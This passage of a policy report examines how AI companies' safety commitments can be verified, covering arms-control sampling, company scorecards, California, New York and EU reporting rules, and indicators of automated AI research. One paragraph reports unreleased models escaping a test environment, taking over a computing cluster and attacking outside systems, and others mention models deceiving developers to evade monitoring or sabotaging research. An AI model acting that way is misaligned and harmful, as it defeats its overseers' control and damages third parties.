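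The protocol also binds only the countries that bring it into force. Iran began applying it voluntarily in 2003, stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 under its nuclear deal with six world powers, and stopped again in 2021.

### New START

The United States and Russia combined declarations and inspections in New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

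Twice a year, the two governments exchanged data on how many of these weapons they had and where. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number. Between exchanges, the governments notified each other of changes, such as moving a missile to another base or retiring one. They had sent more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. The treaty also forbade them to interfere with each other's satellites, so each side had a source of evidence that the other did not control.

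Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The hosts did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, so they risked being caught if they gave a false number for any of them.

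Inspectors check only one missile per visit, but their chance of finding a violation grows with repeated visits. Suppose one in ten of a country's missiles carried an extra warhead. Ten random checks would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one, and twenty checks would have an 88% chance. If only one missile in the whole force carried an extra warhead, inspectors would probably miss it, but it would not affect the military balance. American officials had long applied this standard, considering a treaty verifiable if they could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond.

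Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to stay within its limits. Both governments then stopped exchanging the data the treaty required. After that, the United States could no longer confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, although it saw no sign of a large violation. Satellites could still photograph silos and submarines, but they could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

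The United States could see immediately that Russia was refusing inspections, whereas a false number would have been harder to spot. A treaty can therefore treat refusal as a violation in itself. The United States did so in January 2023, when it formally declared Russia in non-compliance.

### A significant quantity for AI

No AI commitment so far states how large a violation outsiders should be able to detect, how quickly, or with what probability. These standards would differ from one commitment to another.

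A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, which may take hours to transfer and can then be duplicated without limit. Weights are therefore more like microbes than plutonium, since anyone with a single vial of anthrax can grow more. A monthly check would come far too late, so to verify a company's promise to protect its weights, outsiders would have to test its defences before a theft. Computer chips are more like plutonium because they are physical objects and training a frontier model takes a great many of them, so inspectors could apply the sampling formula to them.

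For a promise to test models before releasing them, the timeliness goal depends on the type of release. If a company lets people download the weights, it can't recall them, so the check has to happen before release. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can still withdraw access, so a check within a few days of release might prevent most of the harm.

Reviewers would rarely need to sample released models, because the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments release few enough frontier models to examine every one. Models that a company uses only internally are harder to check. Reviewers who got their list of models from the company would be in the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha, and would need other evidence, such as records of computing use or reports from employees, to find out whether the list was complete.

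## What have attempts to score AI commitments found?

Nobody has the kind of access to AI companies that arms inspectors have when they count missiles and measure plutonium. Academics and campaign groups have therefore scored the companies from outside, mostly using documents the companies publish. Their scorecards show fairly clearly which companies disclose the most, but much less clearly which promises the companies have kept.

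### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and answered yes or no for every company. A company got a yes only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024, such as a technical report, a policy or a blog post. The scorers looked for this evidence by hand and with Perplexity, an AI search engine, and ignored leaks, press reports and other people's analysis.

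Companies earned an average of 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it signed only in July 2024 and had less than six months to publish anything. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more than the company scores.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with 0% |
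|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Attack own models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Apply AI to major social problems | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% | 10 |

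The first and last rows both depend on how the scorers treated promises that did not apply to a company. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, yet they received full scores for marking such content. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

For protecting model weights, the paper's summary reports an average score of 17% with eleven zeros, while its table shows 23% with ten zeros. The figures differ because the table gives Palantir all three points by default, while the summary counts it as a zero. Palantir is a software company that, as far as the scorers knew, does not develop frontier models. Seven of Palantir's 14 points overall are for commitments about things it does not make.

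The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap is automatic, because membership counted as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information. Those indicators are together worth 6.7 percentage points, so they explain at most a fifth of the difference.

### Scoring one promise

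The companies promised to limit access to model weights to "those whose job function requires it". To get a yes, a company had to say publicly that it restricted access to the weights in particular, since limits on access to code or data did not count. Four companies show how this worked:

- OpenAI got a yes because it had described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights.
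- Anthropic got a no. Its safety framework discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to weights.
- Amazon got a no because the scorers found no relevant evidence.
- Palantir got a yes by default.

Anthropic might have earned the point by adding one sentence to its framework. The framework earned it a different point for having a programme to detect insider threats. Salesforce sells such a service but did not get that point, because it had not said that it used the service to protect its own AI systems.

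Some criteria were stricter than others. No company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had paid for a $2 million education fund, but the fund's description covered what AI can do and not its nature, limitations or impact. Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms hinders the detection of child abuse. Wang and colleagues published the reason for every score, so a reader who disagrees with one can change that score and recalculate the total.

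Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%). The whole team then discussed the other 117. The researchers call the 75.6% substantial agreement, but much of it could be due to chance. If both scorers had said yes 53% of the time, as in the final scores, they would have agreed on about 50% of items by chance (0.53² + 0.47²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.51, which statisticians usually call moderate. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic are only one point apart out of 30, so their order means little.

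Some companies have published accounts of how they kept their promises, but the scorers rejected parts of these accounts. Meta said it had shared information about risks by publishing material on what its models can and cannot do. The scorers counted only information that went beyond what was already public, which is a reasonable reading of "sharing" but not the only one. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but had not said that they covered its AI systems. Journalists at MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied.

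### Silence or breach?

A zero in this study means that the scorers did not find enough public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything. A company could fully keep the other seven without telling anyone and score zero on nearly all of them. Companies also have a good reason to say little about security, because describing their defences in detail could help a thief.

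Suppose 12 of the 16 companies run a programme against insider threats, but only two of them mention it publicly. The scorers would record 14 zeros, although only four companies had broken the promise. Nobody can calculate the number of breaches from the zeros without knowing how many companies kept the promise but didn't disclose it.

Silence about existing practices accounted for a large part of companies' low scores in the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the scorecard's history. In October 2023 the team scored ten companies on 100 indicators using only public information, and the average was 37. Seven months later it used the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports that it would publish, and the average for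 14 companies was 58. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of it was innocuous, such as that a company had not used human workers to create its training data.

The companies with zeros on security are not necessarily doing well in private. Wang and colleagues argue that companies that make prominent promises should expect to be judged on public evidence, and that most could reveal more without helping anyone steal a model. At least one company had published something on each of the three security indicators. Giving a zero when a company publishes nothing also gives it a reason to disclose. This is a fair way to measure accountability, but a company that scores zero may still have kept its promise.

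The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) does not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. Similarly removing the three security indicators from the White House study would raise the average score from 53% to 57% and Meta's from 67% to 74%. But companies would then lose no points for disclosing nothing about security. A separate code for missing evidence, like those in the Paris Agreement's tables, would be better.

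### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments required companies to publish a safety framework by February 2025, so any company that published nothing broke its promise. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that monitors technology companies, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−. Even the better frameworks had vague risk thresholds.

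Such grades depend on the grader's judgement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, avoids most of this by recording only what each framework contains. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025. METR's separate list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing rules for managing AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

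| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the framework | 12 |
| Rules for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

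Only six frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, contained conditions for halting both development and release, the two duties in commitment IV of the Seoul text. These companies made up 30% of the signatories, while 60% had published a framework. METR's survey covers what companies wrote, not whether they acted on it. METR is also not a neutral observer of the spread of such frameworks, because it introduced the idea in 2023.

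The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 four of those six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

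The Seoul text allows revisions, so a weaker framework is not automatically a breach, but the promise to stop contains no exception for competition. An observer who recorded only whether each company had a framework would have missed the change.

The institute also found in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still lacked a full framework. This is the clearest failure in any of these exercises because the commitment, the deadline and the evidence were all public.

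### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its July 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or surpass humans), governance, and information sharing. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

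| Company | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Grade | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI, which had answered before, declined this time and fell from fourth place to seventh. The answers may have earned points directly, or more careful companies may be more willing to answer. Reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is another explanation for its fall. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) covers the previous edition, in which five of eight companies took part and the institute presented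 their answers as a win for transparency.

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences in score and hide some larger ones. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, missing the higher grade by 0.02 points. It now has the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 points lower.

Many of the 37 indicators do not concern any promise to a government. A company can lose marks for military contracts, or for its models' results on safety tests that it never agreed to pass. It can lose marks for ignoring the institute's own survey, or for not endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. None of these is evidence of a broken commitment, though they may be good reasons to think less of a company.

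The experts also used no fixed weights within an area, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mainly on whistleblower protection and another on the company's legal structure. This lets experts focus on what they consider most important, but makes the grades hard to reproduce. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether a C means everyone chose C or some chose A and others F. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

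Comparisons between countries need particular care. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) warned that it scored companies on norms such as self-governance, which matter less in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. For the 2026 edition, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. The problem remains, since that edition says the ratings of Alibaba and Z.ai largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership.

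### Has transparency declined?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on whether they disclose information, not on what the information shows, so a company that disclosed very high energy use would still earn the point for energy. The December 2025 edition has 100 yes/no indicators: 34 on what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 on the model itself, and 36 on how people use it. The 13 companies averaged 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

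The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the team had since rewritten many of the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the 17-point drop does not show that companies got worse. Comparing only companies scored in both years removes the effect of the additions, but not that of the new indicators. Among these companies, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

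Companies that stopped disclosing particular facts provide better evidence of a decline in transparency. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but none of them in 2025, when it still ranked third. Wan and colleagues report other such cases, so transparency did decline in places, but the overall average cannot show by how much.

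The way the team gathered evidence probably affected the scores too. Seven companies wrote their own reports and the team compiled the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The three highest scorers all wrote their own reports, while the team compiled those of the three lowest. The top three also sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more documentation than consumers do. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that such companies earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models.

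### Scoring governments

Governments have had less of this scrutiny. The best-known method comes from the G20 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, which checks whether the G20's members keep selected promises from their summits. A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 if it does nothing or acts against the promise. The group can convert an average score into a percentage, where −1 is 0% and +1 is 100%.

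At their New Delhi summit in September 2023, G20 leaders promised to "pursue a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" to AI that maximises its benefits and takes account of its risks. A scorer has to decide how much action on each half of this promise is enough. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, which is strong evidence that it took account of risks. It also offers start-ups access to public supercomputers, which supports innovation. A scorer who accepted both pieces of evidence would give the EU +1, but one who thought the Act held companies back could give it 0.

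Missing information is less of a problem here than with companies, because governments publish their laws and budgets. The promise's loose wording is a bigger problem, because almost any government with an AI strategy could argue for a score of at least 0, which converts to 50%. High scores on such a promise would therefore show that governments had been active, but not that they had reduced any risk.

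### The same companies under different rubrics

The results for four companies show how much a score depends on what the assessment measures. The METR row counts how many of METR's nine elements each company's framework contains.

| Scorecard | Anthropic | Meta | IBM | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, evidence to end of 2024 | 80% | 67% | 53% | Did not sign |
| METR, December 2025 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | No framework for severe risks | 6 of 9 |
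| Wan and colleagues, December 2025 | Middle group (average 36) | Middle group (average 36) | 95 | 14 |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | C+ | D+ | Not graded | F |

Anthropic scores well wherever the questions are about safety, including in the Midas Project's grades. xAI does badly in both indices that gave it an overall score. These results are fairly robust because they hold under quite different scoring rules.

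IBM leads the transparency index, yet it has not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. Most of the index's questions concern subjects such as training data, energy and customers, so anyone who used it to measure whether companies keep their safety commitments would draw the wrong conclusion about IBM.

Meta's and Anthropic's frameworks both contain all nine of METR's elements, but the institute's experts gave Meta's a C− and Anthropic's a B−. The scorers disagree more directly about xAI. METR found conditions for halting a release in its framework, while the institute's report says that no procedure connects a breached threshold to the decision to release. A framework can mention halting without saying who must act, which could satisfy METR but not the institute. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI shares no information about its models' risks.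 This probably differs from METR's finding because the transparency index assessed the documentation of one model, Grok 3, while METR looked at company policy.

Weighting can also change the ranking. In the White House study, Google scores higher than Microsoft, 77% to 73%, when each of the 30 indicators counts equally. When each of the eight commitments counts equally, Microsoft leads by 74% to 72%, because this method gives more weight to the commitments on security and on rewards for reporting flaws, which have fewer indicators and where Microsoft did better. Grades in the institute's index also depend on the inclusion of existential safety, which the institute says the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address. Without that area, Anthropic would rise to a B− and OpenAI would return to a C+.

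Agreement between scorecards is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the scorers borrow from one another. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the transparency index, and two of the four, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the index's 2025 edition. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI, and it uses test results from Stanford. All the scorecards rely heavily on what companies say about themselves, so several could give a company credit for the same false claim about its security.

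## Which data exist, and who holds them?

Regulators, suppliers and the companies themselves hold many records beyond the published documents used for the scorecards. How far a record can be trusted depends partly on who holds it, since a company can withhold or edit its own logs but does not control its electricity supplier's meter readings.

### Documents that anyone can read

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, as well as system cards that describe how they tested new models. Both are free and easy to archive, so an observer can compare this year's version with last year's. But the company decides which test results to include. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) expects companies to advertise strong results and warns that they may leave out weak ones.

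Test scores also go out of date. By February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of all the company's hacking tests, so those tests could no longer show whether its successor was more dangerous. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove wrong. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control.

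Incident databases are the main public source not written by companies. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and a similar OECD monitor collect cases mainly from the news. They are useful for finding examples but poor for measuring trends, because a rise in the count could mean more harm or just more journalists covering AI. An accident inside a company appears in them only if someone discloses it.

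### What regulators receive

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required reports from frontier developers since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice make similar promises.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations in training | Over 10²⁶ operations in training | Generally over 10²⁵ operations |
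| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Risks from models in internal use | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Confidential reports | No separate regular summary |
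| What the public gets | Frameworks and release reports | Frameworks | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | None promised |

California's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a company must publish a safety framework on ten topics, including its risk thresholds, use of outside testers, protection of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. Failing to follow the framework is now a violation of state law. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

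With each new frontier model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outsiders were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. This partly solves a problem with the scorecards, because readers can distinguish between information the company withheld and work it never did.

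Two companies' reports remain difficult to compare. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. One company's published assessment could summarise a month of testing by outside biologists, while another's could summarise an afternoon of automated questions.

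Jurisdictions also differ in what they count as an incident. Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt. A signatory of the EU code would have to tell the AI Office within five days. In California, the theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the company would not have to report it.

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked other organisations' systems, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. One target was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California considered the incident below the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

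The wording of SB 53 suggests why. Two of its four types of critical incident require a death or injury. Another requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases a catastrophic risk. IFP concludes that New York's law would not have required disclosure either. An indicator that counted mandatory reports would therefore have missed an incident serious enough for OpenAI to pause part of its training.

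Most of what California receives stays secret. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and reports from employees are exempt from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents. Outsiders have had no such report in the law's first year. If a report lists six incidents, readers will not know whether six companies had one each or one company had all six. The report could show a trend for the industry but not whether a particular company kept its promises.

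New York exempts reports on incidents and internal risks from disclosure too, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But its new office has more room to act. It can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that these may include extra reporting or publication duties. The state could therefore introduce a new indicator without passing another law. Large developers must also renew a disclosure statement every two years and pay fees that fund the office.

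Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes a bargain in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check it. It calls the law a critical first step, but concludes that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and needs stronger organisations to evaluate models. The contributors know the subject well, but some now work for organisations involved in it. Since working on the study, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the Californian office that receives the reports.

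*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports this. It makes false statements illegal and protects employees who report dangers, but gives no official the power to inspect a company. In November 2026, an expert report described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state and independent testing throughout a model's life. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

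The EU code gives its regulator a fuller picture. Signatories send the AI Office their complete safety framework within five working days of confirming it, and a report on each of their most capable models by the time of release. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights
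- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The code's weakness is that it covers only companies that choose to sign. Meta declined in 2025, though it still has to comply with the AI Act itself.

### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD's reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code is international but voluntary. Its questions fall into seven sections: identifying risks; managing risks and securing systems; publishing information about models; governance and incidents; marking AI-generated content; safety research; and benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers without checking whether they are true.

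Twenty organisations tried out a draft in 2024, and twenty submitted reports in the first public round in 2025. The 2025 group included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, several large Japanese companies, and a private school in South Korea. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not submit reports.

The answers in the reports are hard to compare because they are mostly free text about tests each organisation chose for itself. A reader could use the reports to record which organisations answer and which practices they mention. Ranking the organisations would require a few questions with numerical answers and fixed definitions, such as "How many of last year's models did outsiders test before release?"

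### Records inside companies

Companies' internal records are the most informative. Chan and colleagues expect frontier developers to track computing power carefully, because it is expensive and a large training run takes months of planning. In 2024, many companies stopped publishing how much computing power they use for training, because it reveals their size and efficiency to competitors.

Personnel departments know how many people work on safety, but "safety" has no common definition. An engineer who builds software for testing models may test for both dangerous behaviour and commercial performance. A company could therefore report more safety staff by renaming a team, even if nobody's work changed.

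Companies also hire specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A company could keep these reports private and publish only the share of serious weaknesses it fixed within 90 days.

Logs of what models do inside AI companies are newer and may matter most. Companies that let AI agents work on company code have to decide which actions need a person's approval. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting these decisions in a list, which could show whether a model may start a large training run without approval. The list would record only formal permissions, so it would not show if an employee approves every request within two seconds.

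### How much of AI research is automated?

These internal records became politically important in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They feared that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress until no one could understand or control the results. Any agreement to limit such research would need a way to measure it.

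*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, had already grouped possible indicators into broad abilities, tests of research skills, and signs of automation inside companies. In August, IFP called on companies to publish information of all three kinds, along with how they manage risks and how they intend their models to behave. Chan and colleagues go into the most detail, proposing fourteen measures and rating how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive the result would be. The table shows eight of them.

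| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | High | Low | Tests are tidier than real research |
| Staff surveys on time saved | High | Low | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate | Also rises when chips become more expensive |
| Compute by activity, such as training or internal use | Moderate to high | High | Companies classify activities differently |
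| Actions AI may take without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the rules |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Tracking raises privacy concerns |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | AI may evade detection |
| AI's role in major decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff may play it down |

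No single measure is enough to show that a company is automating its research. If a company spends $7 billion on compute and $3 billion on the rest of its research, compute makes up 70% of the budget. After a 20% rise in chip prices, the same computing costs $8.4 billion and compute's share rises to 74%, even though AI has replaced no staff. Automation would be a more likely explanation if the company shifted compute towards internal AI agents at the same time.

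Some companies have begun to publish figures. Anthropic reported that AI systems did 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. We can't tell from these figures which company had automated more, because Anthropic's is a share of the work and OpenAI's is running time, some of which agents may spend on failed attempts. At OpenAI, people also still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

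METR has tried to measure the overall effect from outside. In its November 2026 report on Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the findings and regrets that Anthropic redacted part of the report. For checking a promise, METR's estimate is still more useful than a figure the company calculates alone.

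OpenAI's publication also reports that in August the company restricted work on a new class of models, Astra, after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra experiments fell by 59.2%, but researchers' shift to other models offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that total computing power for such experiments fell by only about 2%. A commitment to slow down therefore has to specify whether it applies to one class of models or to total computing power, because an indicator that tracked only Astra would have shown a large slowdown, while one that tracked the total would have shown almost none.

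There are two main objections to publishing such measures. The commercial objection is that competitors can use a breakdown of compute to learn what a company is working on and how productive it is. The security objection is that attackers could use details such as permission lists to find weak spots, and that technical findings could help foreign developers catch up.

IFP considers both concerns manageable. It argues that the leading companies in the United States and China already understand most of the general technical trends, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. It thinks the public interest outweighs commercial secrecy for figures about a single company's automation, but it would keep some cutting-edge breakthroughs private. The argument is strongest for coarse figures, such as the share of a budget that goes to compute, because a rival learns little from them. A monthly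 account of which experiments received that compute would reveal much more.

IFP does not want the law to force companies to publish these trends, and would limit mandatory disclosure to risk management, incidents and intended model behaviour. But OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to track their progress publicly, with protection for security and proprietary information, though that exception could be broad.

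Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the sensitive figures confidentially and publish industry totals. This would protect companies and inform the public about the general pace, but it could not show whether a particular company had kept its commitments. To check that, at least the regulator would need each company's figures and some assurance that they were accurate. Companies that fear government intervention have a reason to understate how much they have automated, so Chan and colleagues propose that outside organisations collect some of the data using a common method.

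### What suppliers know

Developers buy chips, rent computers and use electricity, so other businesses hold records of their activity. Chip makers know how many chips they sold and to whom, at least for the first sale. Cloud companies know how many chips each customer used and for how long. Power suppliers meter each site, and commercial satellites photograph new buildings, cooling equipment and substations.

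Records of a data centre's power supply allow a rough estimate of how much computing it could do. A site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment can run about 71,000 chips if each chip, with its share of the server, uses 1.4 kilowatts. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at best and achieves 40% of that in practice, the site can do about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. An outsider who knows only the power supply can therefore conclude that the site could train a model above California's threshold within three months. Electricity records cannot show whether it did, because answering customers' questions also uses electricity.

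Suppliers are also not always independent of AI developers. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and develops its own models, so for much of its work there is no outside cloud company to ask. Microsoft and Amazon are cloud providers that also signed the Seoul commitments. Customers expect their cloud provider to keep their usage confidential. Chip buyers can resell chips or smuggle them abroad. IFP wants the US agency in charge of export controls to maintain a clear view of chip sales, which would help track the original sale but not what happens after resale.

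### Grading the candidates

The grades below are this report's own unofficial judgement. They apply the SDG tiers to the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Tier I means there is an established method and regular data, Tier II means there is an established method but no regular data, and Tier III means there is no method yet.

| Candidate indicator | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company has published a safety framework | I | Anyone can check all twenty companies at any time |
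| Days from a change in the framework to publication of the reasons | II | California's 30-day rule provides a method, but only for large developers |
| Share of frontier models released with a published risk assessment | II | Dates and documents are easy to compare, but many companies have no duty to publish |
| Training compute of each frontier model | II | Laws already use operations as a unit, but many companies keep the figure secret |
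| Compute as a share of research spending | II | Accountants could calculate it from existing records, but companies rarely publish it |
| Power capacity of a developer's data centres | II | Megawatts are a standard unit, but shared sites hide who uses them |
| Share of serious security flaws fixed within 90 days | II | The security industry has scales for severity, but results stay inside companies |
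| Number of critical safety incidents | III | California and the EU define incidents differently |
| Score on tests of dangerous abilities | III | Companies choose their own tests, tools and time limits |
| Share of research staff who work on safety | III | There is no common definition of safety work |
| Share of AI research done with only high-level supervision | III | Companies measure automation in different ways |

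The only indicator in Tier I is also one of the least informative. The six in Tier II lack data mostly because companies do not release them, so a reporting duty could move several into Tier I within a year or two. Those in Tier III need agreed definitions before companies are required to publish them, because otherwise the numbers would misleadingly appear comparable.

### China and other countries

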